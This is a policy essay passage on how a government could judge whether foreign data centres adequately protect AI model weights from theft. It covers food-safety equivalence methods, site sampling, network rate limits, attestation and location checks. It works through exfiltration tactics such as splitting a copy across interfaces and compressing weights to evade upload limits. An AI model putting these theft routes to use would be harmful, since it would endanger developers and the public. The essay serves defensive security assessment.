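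The Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor after 15 years and Privacy Shield after four, and companies sent data to the United States under both arrangements in the meantime. But model weights would need review before the first transfer, by people who don't benefit from the deal. A court could still hear challenges later, but its judgment would mostly protect future models.

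## How could an assessor test equivalence for model weights?

An assessor could test equivalence by specifying what a thief must not be able to do, then checking whether the foreign site prevents it. Comparing the two countries' lists of controls isn't enough, because a foreign rule can look stricter than the home rule and still let a thief extract the weights too quickly. Visiting a few sites isn't enough either, especially if the host country chooses them.

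The most detailed procedure for judging foreign protection in any field is probably the one for food, so it makes a sensible starting point.

### A procedure from food safety

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, has guidelines on when one country should accept another's food inspection. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published them in *Food Import and Export Inspection and Certification Systems*. The method is still in use, and the Philippines made it a national standard in 2025 as BAFS's *Judgment of Equivalence of Food Inspection and Certification Systems*.

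Under the Codex guidelines, the exporting country picks a measure that it wants to replace with one of its own and asks what the measure is for. The importing country explains the risk and specifies an "objective basis for comparison". The exporting country has to show that its own measure achieves the level of protection the importing country has chosen. If the importing country has doubts, it should explain them in detail and, if possible, suggest a remedy. It should also give reasons if it refuses.

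For model weights, the host country would be in the exporter's position and would have to prove that its standards are equivalent. This seems fair, since the host country and its operators hold most of the evidence. But the guidelines also expect the importing country, here the recognising government, to achieve its chosen level in practice through its own measures. A recognising government would breach this principle if it demanded SL4 abroad while its own developers were at SL3, unless it could point to an extra danger abroad, such as a threat from the host state.

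FSIS, the American agency that inspects meat and poultry, judges foreign systems in six steps. The foreign government sends a written request and fills in a long questionnaire. FSIS reviews the documents, audits the system on site, publishes a proposed decision and then makes a final one. Once trade begins, FSIS keeps reviewing documents and auditing the system, and reinspects food at the American border.

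The recognising government has no border check for model weights, because the weights stay in the host country and a stolen copy does not go through that government's inspection. An assessor therefore has to learn more from the data centres themselves.

| Step | What the assessor does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the asset and the attacker | Lists the files and keys to protect, and the thieves to plan for | Inference from RAND's levels |
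| State the required result | Writes down what the attacker must not be able to do | FAO |
| Map the foreign controls | Sets both countries' measures side by side | FAO; arranging them by route of attack is an inference |
| Test law, supervision and practice | Reaches a separate conclusion on each | FAO and FSIS; requiring a pass on all three is an inference |
| Sample facilities | Draws sites at random and visits them | FSIS for site audits; random choice is an inference |
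| Record gaps and compensating measures | Notes what each gap exposes and what makes up for it | FAO; counting only working measures is an inference |
| Set conditions, expiry and grounds for withdrawal | States when the finding stops applying | FAO; a fixed expiry date is an inference |

### Stating a result that someone can test

The assessor should first list exactly what needs protection, including backups, versions adapted for particular customers, and the keys that decrypt the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also protect a model's outputs in their SL5 draft, because a rival could train an imitation on them. A recognising government may reasonably exclude outputs, since customers abroad have to receive them, but it should do so deliberately.

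Next, the assessor needs to establish which attackers the weights must be protected against. "SL4" is a good start, but the assessor also needs to know whether the host state counts as an attacker. If it does, a guard who works for the interior ministry has to be treated as part of the threat.

The required result should then be specific enough for a test to show that a site has failed. For example, it could be that no single employee can read the weights, and that a thief who controls every server needs at least six months to copy them over the network. "Adequate protection" is too vague to test. The Codex guidelines ask countries to state such results in numbers where they can and to allow for uncertainty in the data. FAO accepts that this will be easier for specific requirements than for laws, which usually need a judgement in words.

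The guidelines suggest using side-by-side tables to find the differences between two systems. For weights, each row should probably be a route of attack rather than a control in the home standard. A row headed "technician steals a storage drive" lets the assessor consider encryption as well as a two-person rule, and the row can be included even if the home standard has no control for that route.

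### Law, supervision and practice

An assessor could examine a host country's laws, its enforcement and its operators' practices separately, because a strong law may go unenforced and operators may be careful without being legally required to be. The Codex guidelines sort measures into infrastructure (laws and authorities), programmes (how officials monitor and respond), and requirements for individual facilities. FSIS likewise assesses government oversight and legal authority separately from matters such as sanitation and laboratory testing.

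The assessor should find out whether the law covers every site that will hold the weights and what the regulator can do to an operator who refuses to comply. They also need a local lawyer to list the state bodies that can demand access to the machines, because those powers may be in police or emergency law, which a questionnaire about data centres would miss.

To judge supervision, an assessor could ask the regulator for the last ten serious failures its inspectors found, then check how long each operator took to correct the problem and whether anyone went back to confirm the fix. If the regulator has no failures on file, either its data centres are unusually good or its inspections aren't thorough enough.

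On-site audits then compare practice with the paperwork. FSIS auditors verify that the foreign system works as the foreign authority described it in the questionnaire, according to the agency's *Writing an Audit Report of Foreign Food Safety Inspection Systems*. Some security audits rely much more on paperwork. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* start with checks on whether policies exist, a senior manager has approved them, and staff have been trained. Such checks are cheap and will expose a badly organised company, but an operator can pass them even if a former contractor's account can still access the servers.

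Simulated attacks provide better evidence. CISA's *FY 2025 IG FISMA Metrics Evaluation Guide* (2025), written for the inspectors who audit American federal agencies, suggests penetration tests and red-team results as evidence for some of its metrics. (A red team attacks a system as a real attacker would, with the owner's permission.) One control in NIST SP 800-53 requires an organisation to test whether data can get out. Thiergart and colleagues include this control in their draft but let the organisation decide how often to run the tests. A recognising government should set the frequency, because an operator could otherwise choose to test only once every ten years.

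FSIS considers whether a foreign food inspection system "cumulatively" gives the same protection as the American one. Adding up a system's strengths works for food because a laboratory test may well catch what a slaughterhouse inspector missed. For model weights, RAND warned that a thief needs only one open route, so the assessor should add measures together only when they block the same route.

### A limit that looks stricter than it is

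Suppose a developer wants to store a model with one trillion weights in a host country. At one byte per weight, the file is one terabyte. The recognising government requires that a thief who controls the servers need at least six months to copy the file over the network. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the thief would have to send about 63 kilobytes a second to finish in that time.

The host country's rule limits each network interface to 20 kilobytes a second. Copying one terabyte at that rate takes about 579 days, so the limit looks about three times as strict as necessary.

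But the site has three interfaces, one each for customers, backups and remote maintenance. A thief who controls the servers can send a third of the file through each. He can also compress the weights first, for example to half a byte per weight, which leaves 500 gigabytes to send.

| What the thief does | Data to send | Combined rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses one interface | 1 TB | 20 kB a second | 579 days |
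| Uses one interface and compresses the weights | 0.5 TB | 20 kB a second | 289 days |
| Uses all three interfaces | 1 TB | 60 kB a second | 193 days |
| Uses all three and compresses the weights | 0.5 TB | 60 kB a second | 96 days |

Either method alone would take the attacker more than six months, but combining them would take about three. The foreign control appears on paper to exceed the requirement, but it does not achieve the required result.

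Half a byte is an assumption, and the true figure depends on the model and on how much quality loss the thief will accept. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that upload limits may work poorly if weights compress well. It cites preliminary work suggesting that thieves could compress weights heavily if they could retrain the model afterwards. An assessor should therefore use a cautious figure and have somebody check it every year.

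The American conditions of 2025 had a similar flaw, at least on a literal reading. In paragraph 15(c), BIS applied its six-month test to each interface separately. Each of the three interfaces here would take more than six months on its own, even with compression, so none would have needed the stricter protection.

The obvious remedy is to limit the total output rate. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (2024) explains that such limits work only if they cover every output connection at every place where the weights are stored. Thiergart and colleagues put the limit on the boundary of the whole enclave. In the invented case, that limit would let the three interfaces together send about 32 kilobytes a second. If a second site held another copy under the same limit, a thief with access to both could take half the file from each and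 finish in three months.

A total that low would hurt the data centre's business by limiting how many customers it could serve. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so 32 kilobytes a second is roughly 8,000 tokens, or enough for 200 customers who each receive 40 tokens a second. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests that a data centre could serve more people under the same limit by compressing its answers, since text is generally easier to compress than weights. The most capable model could also send only a few bits at a time to a weaker model outside the data centre, which would write the full reply. Thiergart and colleagues accept that if a model isn't much larger than the outputs that have to leave, the site needs some other control.

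A network limit also doesn't stop a technician from walking out with a drive, and a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes by any method. This is correct only if the 10 gigabytes include data carried out on physical devices.

The assessor can test the limit without accessing the real weights by putting a dummy file on the servers, sending it through all three interfaces at once and measuring the combined rate. The assessor then compares the cables in the room with the network plan to check for an undisclosed fourth interface.

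### How many sites should the assessor visit?

Suppose that 20 per cent of a host country's many data centres are deficient. An assessor who picks one at random has an 80 per cent chance of visiting a sound one. The chance that five random visits all miss the deficient sites is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. With 14 visits, it falls to 0.8^14, or about 4 per cent.

Five clean visits are weak evidence that a country's sites are secure. Fourteen are stronger evidence, because if a fifth of the sites were deficient, the chance of 14 clean visits would be only about 4 per cent. The chance that the country's security is poor also depends on what the assessor knew before the visits, so it cannot be read directly from the 4 per cent figure.

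| Random visits | 20% deficient, and visits always reveal it | 20% deficient, but visits reveal it half the time | 5% deficient, and visits always reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 77% |
| 14 | 4% | 23% | 49% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 4% | 21% |

Each figure in the table is the chance that the assessor finds nothing wrong. The calculation assumes that the assessor draws from a complete list, that every site is equally likely to be chosen, and that the country has many more sites than the assessor visits. If a country has only ten sites and two are deficient, five random visits miss both about 22 per cent of the time. With so few sites, it would be reasonable to visit them all.

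The right-hand column is worrying for model weights because a thief needs only one weak site. In a country where one site in 20 was weak, an assessor could easily visit 14 sites without finding a weak one. Sampling is therefore better at showing whether a host country supervises its data centres properly than at showing that every site is safe.

Choosing sites at random is also harder to arrange than it sounds. In May 2015, when China was applying to export slaughtered poultry to the United States, American auditors visited several slaughterhouses that the Chinese government had selected, according to WATTAgNet's *FSIS explains standards for equivalence in poultry trade*. If a host government knows which of its sites are weak, it can keep the assessor away from them. He will then find nothing wrong however many sites he visits, and will learn only that the country has at least that many presentable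 ones.

Announced visits have a milder version of the same problem. A week's notice gives an operator time to repair a lock, hire extra guards and close old accounts, so a visit is less likely to reveal the usual state of the site. A badly designed network is much harder to rebuild in a week, so notice does less harm to checks of network design. The two governments could agree that the assessor will name the site on the morning of the visit, with visas and clearances arranged in advance.

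The assessor may also want to visit sites that worry him. FSIS directs its audits towards foreign systems that seem riskier, which is a good way to find problems. But targeted visits distort any estimate for the whole country, as they did in the nuclear visits that GAO studied. The assessor could draw 14 sites at random, add a few suspicious ones, and keep the two sets of results separate. If the host refuses access to a site on the random list, he should count it as deficient rather than draw a replacement.

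An assessor could carry out remote checks between visits. USDA reports that a Codex committee sent draft guidelines on remote audits for final adoption in 2023. Remote audits should suit data centres better than slaughterhouses, because an assessor can read logs and settings from anywhere. However, the operator controls what the logs and the camera show.

### Gaps, conditions and expiry

Few foreign sites will match the home standard on every route of attack. For each gap, the assessor should record what a thief could do, which other measure would stop it, and the evidence that the measure works. The host country can then respond with more evidence or a changed proposal, as the Codex guidelines allow. In the hypothetical case, the host could replace the limit on each interface with one for the whole building, and the assessor could repeat the test within days.

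The assessor should count only measures already in operation. A planned upgrade does not prevent theft until it is finished, so until then the assessor should write that the host has not shown equivalence on the route of attack the upgrade is meant to block. This is less insulting than a finding that the site is insecure, and often more accurate.

A favourable finding needs conditions, because small changes can make it wrong. If the developer compresses the model to half its size to save memory, or replaces it with a model that small, a thief can copy it in half the time. The finding should therefore state the limit as a minimum copying time and name the smallest file to which it applies. Adding a network interface should require a new test.

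The Codex guidelines recommend that both countries tell each other promptly about significant changes. They also recommend regular audits and an agreed procedure for termination. The exporting country may also keep a list of approved establishments. FAO notes that the importing country can still refuse goods from any of them, and can have an establishment removed from the list if it gives its reasons. A list of approved data centres would let a recognising government remove one site without a dispute over the whole country.

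The guidelines do not set an expiry date, and FSIS's *Verifying the Ongoing Equivalence of Foreign Food Safety Inspection Systems* relies on recurring reviews and audits instead. For weights, a fixed term of perhaps two years would be safer, because models and chips change quickly. It would also require the host country to show that its protection is still good enough, rather than leaving the recognising government to show that it has got worse.

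Grounds for withdrawing the finding early should include false evidence, a test failure left uncorrected at the deadline, and repeated refusal to open sites on the random list. A new law that gives the state access to the machines should at least suspend the finding until the assessor has studied the law.

### Who should assess, and who accredits the assessors?

Officials of the recognising government have the clearest loyalty and can read intelligence reports, but there are few of them and the host country may not want them in its buildings. The host country's regulator knows the local law and can visit often, but it is a poor judge of whether its own state might steal the weights. Private firms can supply more people, but the operator usually pays them.

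Under the Codex guidelines, inspectors should have no direct commercial interest in what they inspect, and nobody should certify anything they do not personally know or cannot ascertain. Security firms often sell advice as well as assessments. On its page *The Framework for AI Diffusion*, the American assessor Coalfire offered both help with the 2025 export rule and the yearly assessment that the rule required. A firm can properly sell these services to different clients, but it should not assess a site it has advised. The recognising government could also choose the assessor and collect the fee from the operator.

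A mixed team would probably work best. An official from the recognising government would lead it and judge the law and the secret evidence, private specialists would test the machines, and an official from the host country would accompany them.

The private specialists need accreditation that both governments accept. There are three plausible ways to arrange it:

- The recognising government accredits every firm itself, as the 2025 American conditions required through FedRAMP. This gives it the most control, but few local firms may qualify.
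- The host country accredits firms against agreed criteria, and the recognising government checks the host's accreditation body instead of each firm.
- Both governments use assessors from a third country, which FAO expressly allows for food. Such assessors have less reason to favour either side, but another country's citizens then learn how to get into the building.

Accreditation by the host state seems best unless that state is itself a suspected thief, because it will produce more assessors who know the local language and law. The Codex guidelines require accredited bodies to meet objective criteria for competence, independence and impartiality. The authorities should reassess these bodies regularly and be able to withdraw accreditation.

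The two governments could test how well each team finds weaknesses, which written criteria cannot show, by sending the teams separately into a practice site with, say, ten planted weaknesses. If a team finds only five, a visit by that team may miss a deficient site about half the time, and 14 clean visits become much weaker evidence. The Codex guidelines already allow a pilot study before countries sign an agreement, which would be a good time for this trial.

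Somebody also has to check the people who make equivalence decisions. The US Agriculture Department's inspector general recommended that FSIS strengthen its oversight of the equivalence process and revise its audit guidance (USDA OIG, 2017). The same office had already audited FSIS's work in 2005 and 2008, so even an agency with long experience still had improvements to make.

### Evidence that one side wants to keep secret

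The Codex guidelines call for an audit plan that settles confidentiality before anyone travels. They also call for a draft report, sent to both countries, with supporting evidence for each conclusion. This second requirement is hard to meet if part of the evidence is secret.

The assessor can often leave sensitive material at the site. He can study the network plan there, run the copying test and take away only the measured rate and his conclusion. The recognising government then has to trust his judgement, so it should send two assessors who reach their conclusions separately.

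The recognising government may know about a weakness from an intelligence report but be unable to reveal how it knows. It could instead have the assessor test for the weakness. If a spy has learned that a contractor's account opens the key server, the assessor can test every contractor's account. The host can then examine and dispute the failed test without learning anything about the spy.

Secret law is harder to assess because a physical inspection won't reveal it. The assessor can ask the host state for a written statement of all its powers to enter the data centre, and compare it with what the assessor's own government knows. If the host refuses to show the evidence to anyone the recognising government trusts, the assessor should record the point as unproven. Otherwise, a host country could get an easier assessment by withholding evidence.

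## When must the individual facility still be checked?

A recognising government should check the individual facility when it will hold a model whose theft could be catastrophic, or when the host country can't show that it supervises its data centres properly. For less dangerous models in a trusted country that supervises its data centres well, a country-wide finding can be enough. However, facility checks do little to stop a host government that later decides to take the weights.

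### When the host government is the danger

A host government could openly seize the machines, or secretly order the operator to let its officers use them. Seizure is easier to deal with because the developer will notice its servers going offline. If the drives hold only encrypted weights and the keys are abroad, the government gets the chips but probably not the model. After a secret order, the machines keep running as usual, so the developer has no reason to stop sending the keys.

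A serious objection to relying on equivalence alone is that a country can have excellent rules against break-ins by criminals and still give its intelligence service access. The Schrems judgments found roughly this about American protection of personal data.

Visiting the data centre offers little protection against the host government. An inspector can look for equipment that the operator can't explain, but can't rule out a future government order to hand over the weights. It helps more to study the host's laws, which a country-wide finding already covers, and to keep the encryption keys out of the host's reach. If the recognising government still thinks the host would try to steal the weights, it should tell developers to keep them at home.

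Governments other than the host state's may also be able to compel access, through orders to the company that runs the data centre. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a law proposed in June, would regulate the cloud services that European public bodies buy. According to the Commission, three non-European companies control over 70 per cent of the European cloud market, and foreign governments could make them hand over data or cut off a service.

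Cloud companies have responded with versions of their services for Europe, but the Commission argues that foreign law can still reach them. The US CLOUD Act compels American companies to hand over data they host. According to Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, indicated that the Act makes the proposal's stricter requirements "difficult to reach".

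A finding about the host country alone would miss the danger that a facility's foreign owner may pose. Suppose an American developer stores weights in a Saudi data centre that a Chinese company owns. Even if Saudi law fully protects the weights, Chinese law may oblige the owner to help China's intelligence services. Somebody therefore has to check who owns and runs each facility, though they can do this from company records without a visit.

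A host state could also give up some of its powers in advance. Saudi Arabia consulted in April 2025 on a draft law that would allow "data embassies". Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* defines one as a data centre that is physically in one country but under the legal jurisdiction and control of another. The draft has three versions of the idea:

- In a private hub, a foreign government runs the data centre for its own use, with sovereign immunities.
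- In an extended hub, an approved private operator runs it under an agreement with the foreign government.
- In a virtual hub, a local company runs it, but a foreign country's law governs the customers' data.

An American developer would probably need an extended hub, because it is not a government but would want more protection than a local company's promise. Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* describes an extended hub's privileges as "limited", compared with "diplomatic-like" ones for a private hub. A developer would want to know whether those limited privileges bar officials from entering the building. Saudi Arabia had not enacted the draft law by spring 2026, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

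If such a law did ban entry, it would make compelled access illegal and more embarrassing for the host, and it would be good evidence in a country-wide finding. But it wouldn't physically stop anyone, so the developer should still keep the keys elsewhere.

### Weak sites and findings that go out of date

A theft from one weak site can permanently end a developer's control over a model. If a developer keeps copies at 40 sites, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, the chance of a theft from at least one site is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33 per cent. Halving the risk at every site would reduce this to about 18 per cent. Keeping the model at only five of the sites, with no change to their security, would instead reduce it to about 5 per cent.

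The best response to this objection may therefore be to store the most dangerous models at fewer sites. Some customers would get slower service, but the remaining sites would be few enough to check one by one.

A country-wide finding can also hide large differences between facilities. A developer's purpose-built data centre may be next door to one that rents space to any paying customer. The host government can deal with this by keeping a list of approved facilities, as governments do for defence companies, but it first has to know which data centres are in the country. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their power use and their imports of GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. These figures should help officials notice a large new site, but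 not judge its security.

Protection also weakens after the finding. Kim observes that after a government approves an export licence, it is difficult to track in real time who is using how much computing power and on what terms. Security is at least as hard to track. Suppose that each month 2 per cent of the secure sites change in a way that would let a thief in, and nobody notices. For example, a contractor might leave and their account might stay open. Of the sites that were secure at the start, about 22 per cent (1 − 0.98^12) would be insecure after a year and about 38 per cent after two years.

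A site visit goes out of date just as fast as a country-wide finding. On the same assumptions, if inspectors visited every site once a year and operators fixed every fault the inspectors found, more than a fifth of the sites would still be insecure just before the next visit. Checks every three months would cut this to about 6 per cent. This loss of security over time is a good reason to check often, preferably automatically, but not to prefer yearly visits to a country-wide finding that the government keeps current.

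Facility checks have their clearest advantage at the highest security levels. A country-wide finding compares the host's standard with the recognising government's own, but nobody has a settled standard for SL4 or SL5, and RAND's experts disagreed about what would work. Comparing the rules may not show whether a site would withstand an intelligence agency, whereas a team authorised to attack the site can at least report whether it got in.

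For now, the recognising government should take part in these attacks itself, because few regulators are likely to have tested a data centre against an attacker of that strength. Once the host's regulator has run several with foreign experts watching, it could reasonably run them alone and send the results abroad.

### The case against inspecting every facility

Inspecting every facility would take a lot of scarce expertise. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast about the American AI export rule of January 2025, Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant for RAND, said that BIS had quite limited enforcement capacity. He said it would be very hard to check every data centre and chip without knowing where they all were. Another guest, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that Malaysia alone had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta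 had worldwide at the start of 2024.

How much this matters depends on the number of sites. If a thorough inspection takes six specialists a month, including preparation and the report, one team can do about 11 a year. Inspecting 40 sites every year would take four teams, or 24 people, which a large government could surely manage. Inspecting 400 would take more than 200 people, and there may not be that many qualified people willing to work for a government salary.

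Inspections can also expose secrets, because inspectors learn how the site's defences work and may see other customers' data. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, a study of five international security arrangements, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) report that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. If the United States now asked to inspect foreign data centres, the hosts could fairly point out that it had refused to take a similar risk.

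Relying on consultation also has risks. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. By contrast, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of a suspected violator at 12 hours' notice, and the suspect has no right to refuse.

Host countries may also see foreign inspectors as an intrusion on their sovereignty. The European Commission describes computing infrastructure as a strategic resource and wants Europe to depend less on foreign companies for it. American rules already apply in allied countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns data-centre owners that the November 2026 rule on remote access may affect their relationships with customers even in an allied country. These governments would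 find regular visits by American inspectors even harder to explain to their citizens than such rules.

The Commission's proposal also conflicts directly with some ways of protecting weights. The proposal sorts cloud services into four levels. A service under foreign control could qualify for level 3 only if the Commission had found that the foreign country met six conditions, including having no measures to compel the provider to degrade or disrupt its service.

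If the United States could order an American cloud company to withhold the encryption keys for a model stored in Frankfurt after a suspected theft, the weights would be safer there. But on a strict reading, this would also give the United States the power that the Commission objects to, and American cloud companies could lose the chance to sell level 3 services to European governments. The proposal does tolerate sanctions and similar foreign measures that are legitimate under European law, so the two sides might be able to agree on a narrow exception for theft.

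Another two of the six conditions require the foreign country to keep its market open to European cloud services and to give them equivalent access to its public contracts. These conditions have nothing to do with security. A government that asks to inspect data centres abroad should expect hosts to make similar demands in return, including a request to inspect its own. A host country with few models in American data centres may ask for chips or investment instead.

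A right to inspect may also disappear when relations get worse. Russia halted inspections under New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in August 2022. Six months later it suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Wasil and colleagues note that both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits on weapons, but that compliance became harder to confirm. An agreement on weights should therefore automatically end permission to store the most dangerous models if the host stops admitting inspectors.

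### Could technical checks replace some visits?

Inspectors can check some of what they look for remotely, which would save time and keep foreign officials out of the building. None of the three main techniques is yet good enough to replace a visit where the host state itself might tamper with the machines.

| Technique | What it can show | What it leaves open | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
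| Remote attestation | That a genuine chip has started the approved software | Flaws in that software, misuse by authorised staff, physical tampering | On sale, but not dependable against a state with access to the machines |
| Encryption during computation | Nothing by itself, but it stops ordinary administrators from reading the weights in memory | Physical attacks, and copying by people or programs with permission to read the weights | On sale, with the same weakness |
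| Chip location checks | That a chip is within a certain distance of a known computer | Whether anyone has copied the weights | Demonstrated, and in limited use |

Remote attestation lets a developer check what software a distant machine is running. When the machine starts, a protected part of the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If the fingerprint matches the one the developer expects, the developer sends the key that decrypts the weights.

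This could replace a visit to check whether the operator had installed the right software. It could also run every day, which would help with the problem of decay. But a genuine copy of the approved software may still contain a flaw, and an employee with a valid account may still misuse it. The developer also has to trust the manufacturer, and trust that the hardware can keep its signing key secret from someone who has physical possession of the machine.

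RAND includes encryption during computation, known as confidential computing, in SL4. It works well with attestation because the developer can require proof that the encryption is on before sending the key. It remains a weak defence against a host state, whose officers can tamper with the machines. Fully homomorphic encryption, in which the machine never decrypts the data, is stronger but still far too slow for a frontier model.

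Location checks are the most politically advanced of the three. They work because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a trusted computer in Riyadh sends a chip a question and gets the answer two milliseconds later, the signal has gone there and back, so the chip can be at most 300 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but he can make it seem closer only by extracting its secret key and letting another device in Riyadh answer for it.

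The technique appears to work. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling China new bill* (2025) cites two people with direct knowledge who said Google already tracked the location of AI chips in its own data centres. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) mentions a demonstration of signal-delay checks with Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Nvidia has also built a monitoring tool for its customers and confirmed that it could tell which country their chips were in.

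In public, the industry has been more doubtful. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

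Under the bill, American officials could accept on-site audits, company statements or location signals. Infobae adds that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, found location signals to be the cheapest option. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that the March version calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, so an operator could move incriminating objects before the auditors arrived. The objection is sound, though Rehman has no legal background. In December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which still had to pass.

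Location checks are less useful for protecting weights than this attention suggests, because somebody can copy a model from chips that are all in the right building. The checks also need an outside connection, so they don't suit the completely isolated networks in the SL5 draft. They are most useful together with attestation. A developer could send its decryption keys only to a chip that proved its identity, its software and its approximate location, which would make stolen or relocated servers much less useful to a thief.

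Host countries may object to technical checks too. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that American calls for location checks led China's cybersecurity regulator to question Nvidia about hidden access to its chips. Nvidia strongly denies any such access exists. Friendlier governments might have the same worry, especially if the checks included a power to switch chips off. The current bill contains no such power, but Foster plans to propose a stricter one in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online. A European government would have good reason to ask who could withdraw that licence.

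Technical checks can replace visits made to confirm settings, software and machine locations. Someone still has to visit the site to look for tampering, test the guards and check that the cables match the plan.

### Three designs compared

A recognising government has three main ways to combine country-wide findings with facility checks.

| Design | What favours it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
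| Country finding alone | A trusted host, a regulator with a good record, many sites, and models that need only SL3 | One mistake affects every site in the country |
| Country finding, plus facility checks for the most capable models | A few dangerous models at a few sites | Somebody must decide in time which models need the check |
| Facility approval throughout | Very few sites, or a host country without laws on weight security | Slow and intrusive, and the government still has to study the host's law |

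Relying only on a country-level finding makes sense if the theft of any model held in that country would do limited harm. The recognising government would accept that some sites had weak security and rely on the host's regulator to find them. It should not choose this approach just because it lacks inspectors. If it can't check the few sites that hold dangerous models, it can limit what developers send there.

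Approving every facility individually suits the early years of storing weights abroad, when developers use only a handful of sites. It also lets a government work with a host that has no relevant law, as the United States did when it attached its own conditions to a Saudi university's supercomputer. But inspecting a building doesn't reveal the host state's powers to enter it. A government that approved 20 facilities without studying the country's law could overlook those powers at all 20.

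The combined design is probably the best for most governments. It sends scarce inspectors where theft would do the most harm and lets the host's regulator supervise the rest, much as American nuclear law requires prior approval for storing plutonium but not ordinary reactor fuel. The design requires few inspections only if developers keep their most capable models at a few foreign sites. If a developer wanted to put its best model in 200 data centres, the government would have to inspect all 200, and should probably not allow it.

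The European Commission's cloud proposal is the closest recent example of the combined approach, although it covers public-sector cloud services rather than weights. At level 3, a favourable country finding only makes a foreign-controlled service eligible for an audit, and the auditors must have access to the relevant data and premises. The provider must have the result reviewed every year and report material changes as soon as possible. The proposal has no procedure for recognising foreign countries at level 4, the highest level.

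It is stricter than the combined design in one respect, because every service at level 2 or above needs an independent audit. Only level 1 relies on the provider's own assessment. The law firm CMS, in *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*, says that foreign providers can participate at the lower levels but have restricted access to more sensitive work.

The proposal also has a sensible rule for auditors. They must not have sold the provider related services in the 12 months before the audit, they must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards, and their fee can't depend on the result. A government could copy this rule almost word for word for assessors of weight security.

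The timetable would suit weights less well. After the audit, a national authority has 60 days to assess the evidence, and the other member states then have 60 days to object. That is about four months even if nobody objects or asks for more information, and developers may release a new model in that time. A recognising government should therefore approve a facility for a class of models, such as all those that need SL4, instead of repeating the procedure for each one. The developer could then send a new model of that class without waiting, provided its weight file wasn't much smaller than the one the assessors tested with.

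The government also has to decide which class a model belongs to before the developer sends it abroad. If the developer's tests are unfinished or ambiguous, the safest course is to require a facility check. The government can relax the requirement later, for instance when another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model.
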